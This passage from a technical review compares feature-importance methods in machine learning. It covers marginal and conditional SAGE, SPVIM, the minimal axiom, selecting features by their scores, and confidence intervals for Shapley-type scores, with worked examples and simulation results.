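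In SPVIM, the analyst chooses the measure of predictive power, and a feature's score depends on that choice. Suppose that knowing a borrower's age changes the risk of default from 10% to somewhere between 5% and 20%, depending on the age. The best yes-or-no prediction is still "no default" for everyone, so age scores zero if the measure is accuracy, but it scores above zero if the measure uses the probabilities.

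### The minimal axiom

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proposes a different condition for zero importance. Under its "minimal axiom", a feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature is independent of the outcome given all the other features. A feature therefore matters only if it carries information about the outcome that the others lack. The features that matter form the Markov blanket, the smallest set that contains all the information the features hold about the outcome. Statisticians look for this set when they select variables.

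Conditional SAGE violates the axiom. The paper simulates an outcome proportional to $X_0$, with a second feature $X_1$ that has a correlation of 0.6 with $X_0$ and no effect of its own. The axiom requires $X_1$ to score zero because it adds nothing once $X_0$ is known. However, the formula for two features gives it a conditional score of 18% of the output's variance. The paper describes such scores as potential false discoveries.

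For the best possible model, marginal SAGE meets the "if" half of the axiom. If a feature adds nothing to the others, the model can omit it, and its marginal score is zero. Marginal SAGE is said to meet the "only if" half too, but that half fails in special cases. If the best model is $2x_1 - 1.6x_2$, for example, the marginal score of $x_2$ is zero even though $x_2$ carries information that $x_1$ lacks. The "if" half can also fail when the model is fitted rather than ideal, as the house number's score of −1 shows.

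A score based on squared error can also miss a feature that affects only the variance of the outcome. In an example the paper takes from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome is normal with mean $X_1$ and variance $X_2$. The best prediction under squared error is $X_1$, so any score based on that prediction and squared error misses $X_2$ when the two features are independent. The paper rules out such cases by assuming that the noise is independent of the features.

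Like a leave-one-out study, the axiom would give zero to both height in centimetres and height in inches, because each duplicates the other. The paper avoids this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. Near duplicates are still allowed, and a measure of unique information may give them both very small scores. Such scores are useful to a hospital that wants to drop a redundant test, since it needs to know what each test adds to the rest, but they would mislead one that wants to know whether height matters at all.

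Verdinelli and Wasserman criticise Shapley's axioms in *Feature Importance* (2023), arguing that it is unclear why importance should depend on every possible submodel, or why it should be additive when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. A SAGE score can be read in units of loss and a Shapley effect as a share of variance, but neither number corresponds to anything that would happen if an analyst removed the feature.

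Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a measure that doesn't change with correlation and equals the squared coefficient in a linear model with standardised features. Neither version of SAGE does this. For $2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, their measure would give 4 and 1, against 5.6 and 2.6 for marginal SAGE and 4.64 and 3.56 for conditional SAGE. A counterargument in the minimal axiom paper is that ignoring correlation isn't always desirable. In a model of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area share much of their information, and someone interested in unique contributions would want a lower score for both.

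### Choosing features by their scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen constructed counterexamples to the common practice of keeping only the highest-scoring features. The problem is easy to reproduce because Shapley values are designed to divide credit fairly among all the features, not to find a good small set.

One model in Gnasso's simulations outputs $2x_1 + x_3$. It does not use $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The conditional scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 2.72, 1.28 and 1.00, so an analyst who keeps the top two features would choose $x_1$ and $x_2$, which explain 4 of the output's 5 units of variance. With the marginal scores of 4, 0 and 1, the analyst would choose $x_1$ and $x_3$, which explain all 5.

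Marginal scores can fail just as badly. In the model $2x_1 - 1.6x_2$, the marginal score of $x_2$ is zero, yet retraining without it would lose 64% of the explained variance. Dividing credit among duplicates can also make an important feature rank too low. If the outcome is $2x_1 + 1.5x_4$, with independent features, and the dataset contains three copies of $x_1$, each copy has a conditional score of 1.33, while $x_4$ has a score of 2.25. $x_4$ therefore ranks first, although a single copy of $x_1$ explains almost twice as much variance.

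The November 2026 study includes a case in which three reasonable measures all disagree. The outcome is $ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent, and $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$ with a correlation of $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and standard normal features, the importance of each feature is:

| Feature | Alone | Beyond all the others | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| $W$ | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
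| $Q$ | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

The proxy's Shapley score is positive because $Q$ helps predict the product when $W$ is known and $Z$ isn't. The study doesn't count this as a mistake, since a hospital might be able to afford only the proxy. It recommends the second column for deciding whether to collect one more measurement, and Shapley scores for dividing credit among correlated measurements of the same thing.

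Selecting features by score still often works. The study also gave each method the number of features the response used and checked whether the top-ranked ones were correct. With conditional SAGE and ten features, the top-ranked features for both pretrained models included about 98% of the used features in the nonlinear scenarios. In practice, that number is unknown, and a ranking alone doesn't show how many features to select.

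### Confidence intervals for SPVIM

A confidence interval can provide a stopping point, provided that it covers all the relevant errors. Williamson and Feng derived one for SPVIM in 2020. They fit each coalition's model on one part of the data and measure its performance on another, so that overfitting doesn't inflate the scores. If the number of sampled coalitions is $\gamma$ times the number of rows $n$, the variance of the estimate is approximately

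$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\sigma^2_{\text{rows}} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\sigma^2_{\text{coalitions}}\Bigr).$$

The first term is the error from having a limited number of rows, and the second is the error from sampling coalitions. Increasing $\gamma$ reduces only the second, so beyond a certain point sampling more coalitions barely improves the estimate. The formula leaves out model error, which Williamson and Feng assume is negligible because the fitted models approach the best ones faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Paillard and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic.

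A score of exactly zero needs separate treatment. If a feature adds nothing to any coalition, the best models with and without it make identical predictions, so the difference in their performance doesn't vary from row to row. The first term of the variance is then zero and the second shrinks as the number of coalitions grows, so a test based on the formula would reject too often. Williamson and Feng split the data to avoid this. On one part they estimate the feature's score plus the performance of a constant prediction, and on the other they estimate the performance of the constant prediction alone. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the variance of their difference doesn't vanish. The same test can check whether the importance exceeds some small threshold, which is often more useful than checking whether it exceeds zero.

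A simulation tested the method on data with 200 features, of which three affected the outcome and four others were correlated with those three. It used 1,000 datasets at each of five sample sizes from 500 to 4,000 rows. Coverage rose to the intended 95% as the samples grew, even though the models were boosted trees, which don't necessarily meet the $n^{-1/4}$ condition. The test rejected at the intended rate for an irrelevant feature and almost always for the three features that affected the outcome. It had little power for the four correlated features, whose true scores were 0.04 or less. Because those scores aren't zero, the test should flag most of the correlated features too with enough data.

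In the intensive care data, the intervals were quite wide despite 4,000 patient records. Scores from boosted trees and scores from neural networks had a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.71 for SPVIM and 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP.

SPVIM refits the model instead of filling in missing features. With $R^2$ as the measure, a coalition's value is the share of the outcome's variance that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$ explains, which is a conditional quantity. The original SPVIM paper therefore doesn't support Gnasso's description of its intervals as relying on a sampling scheme closely tied to the marginal interpretation. Valid intervals for scores that account for dependence between features existed before 2026, but only for the best possible model. There were none for the conditional scores of a particular model.

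### Confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP

Whitehouse and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values of the true regression function, under marginal sampling. The obvious way to estimate these quantities is to train a model, compute its SHAP values and average their absolute values or squares. The error of this estimate is of the same order as the model's error, which is usually too large for a valid interval.

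The estimator adds two correction terms, one for errors in the SHAP values and one for errors in the regression. The second uses the actual outcomes, so it can detect, for example, that the model's predictions are too low in some region. After these corrections, small errors in the fitted functions affect the result only through their products and squares, much as with SPVIM.

Absolute values cause an extra difficulty, because $|u|$ has a corner at zero, where the usual approximations fail. Many features have no effect on some of the cases, so SHAP values of exactly zero are common. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with the smooth function

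$$|u|\tanh(\beta|u|),$$

which is close to $|u|$ except near zero. With $\beta = 10$, a SHAP value of 1 counts almost in full and a value of 0.1 counts as 0.076. They let $\beta$ grow with the sample size, fast enough for this distortion to disappear and slowly enough for the correction terms to keep working.

If the feature is irrelevant, the variance of the estimate is zero and the interval is again unreliable. Whitehouse and colleagues set a minimum for the variance, which makes the interval wider than necessary but still valid. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) instead adds the value zero to the ordinary interval for its Shapley-type scores, unless a separate test rejects the hypothesis of no importance.

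The theory has a condition that excludes many datasets with correlated features. For each coalition $S$, consider the ratio

$$\frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\text{rest}})}{p(x)},$$

which shows how much more common a row is under marginal sampling than in the real data. The condition limits how large this ratio can get: its average to a power slightly above 2 must be finite. Whitehouse and colleagues call this mild. For two jointly normal features, however, it holds only if the correlation is below 0.5 in size, so it excludes the lending example. It also excludes any dataset in which marginal sampling creates impossible rows, because the ratio is then infinite. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the reason for it is the extrapolation problem in another form. No confidence interval can make up for missing data about rows that never occur.

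### Confidence intervals for conditional scores

Gnasso's method, from September 2026, gives intervals for the conditional scores of a given model $f$. The method estimates the Shapley effects of $f$, so an interval that excludes zero shows that a feature carries information about the model's output, but not whether the model is good.

The method divides the data into three folds, fits a sampler on two of them and estimates a score for each row in the third. It repeats this until each fold has been the third one. Each row's estimate is an average over 30 orderings. The final score is the mean of the $n$ row estimates, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

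The losses need a correction. With $B$ draws, the squared error of the average prediction is too high by the variance of the draws divided by $B$, as in SAGE's algorithm. In the lending example with $B = 20$, this would raise income's score by 0.136 and education's by 0.064. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, averages each half separately to get $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, and replaces the squared error with

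$$\bigl(f(x) - \hat v_a\bigr)\bigl(f(x) - \hat v_b\bigr).$$

Suppose that $f(x) = 4$, the true conditional average is 2, and each half's average is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The correct squared error is 4. Multiplying the differences between $f(x)$ and each half's average gives 9, 3, 3 or 1, with a mean of 4. Squaring the error of the combined average instead gives 9, 4, 4 or 1, with a mean of 4.5. The product is correct on average because the two halves' estimation errors are independent and so cancel. Whitehouse and colleagues independently developed a similar correction.

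Gnasso's first simulation used the model $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with five independent normal features and 500 rows. The 95% intervals contained the true scores in 91% to 96% of 100 datasets, about as close to 95% as can be expected from so few repetitions. In a similar model, the test rejected zero in 5% of datasets when zero was the true value, and it detected a coefficient of 0.25 in 99%.

Coverage fell when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated:

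| Correlation | Coverage for $x_1$ | Coverage for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Coverage got worse with more data. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage for $x_1$ fell from 0.76 with 500 rows to 0.46 with 2,000. Gnasso attributes this to the features being nearly collinear, which makes the conditional distributions hard to estimate, and recommends grouping such features or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

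There is a simpler possible explanation. Gnasso's formula doesn't say that each row gets its own orderings. If the program reuses the same 30 orderings for all the rows in a fold, there are only 90 in total, however large the dataset is. At a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ adds 8.41 to a coalition without $x_2$ and 0.76 to one with it, so the error from sampling 90 orderings is about 0.40. The standard error doesn't include it, because all the rows in a fold share it. Adding it to the reported standard errors nearly reproduces the actual spread of the estimates:

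| Rows | Reported standard error | Actual spread | Spread expected with 90 shared orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Gnasso checked that using more than 30 orderings made no material difference, but the check used independent features. In a linear model with independent features, a feature adds the same amount in every ordering, so the number of orderings can't matter. If shared orderings are the cause, drawing new ones for each row would fix the problem. So would using each ordering together with its reverse, which puts $x_1$ before $x_2$ exactly half the time.

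Using the wrong copula also reduces coverage. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were most closely linked at low values but the sampler assumed a Gaussian copula, coverage was 0.80 for $x_1$ and 0.88 for $x_2$. The score of $x_1$ was too low by about 0.11 and that of $x_2$ too high by 0.09, so some of the credit due to $x_1$ had gone to $x_2$. Gnasso proves an upper limit on such errors that depends on how far the best-fitting copula of the assumed type is from the true one. More data doesn't reduce this error, but it does narrow the interval around the wrong value, so coverage eventually falls towards zero.

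An interval with poor coverage can still reliably exclude zero if the true score is far from zero. In the simulation with the unused feature $x_2$, the conditional intervals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ contained the true scores in only 77% and 70% of the datasets, but the interval for $x_2$ excluded zero in every dataset.

Testing several features at once increases the risk of false positives. With 20 irrelevant features and a 5% threshold, one will pass by chance on average. Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the chance of any false positive in confirmatory work, and the expected share of false positives among the features that pass in exploratory work. Gnasso uses a Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to limit the chance of any false positive, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

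With that correction, all eight features were significant in a boosted-tree model of concrete strength, as were all eight in a model of Californian house prices. The scores still varied widely. In the concrete model, age scored 108, cement 65 and fly ash 5. When features are correlated, almost every one carries some information about the output, so a large enough dataset will make nearly all the conditional scores significant.
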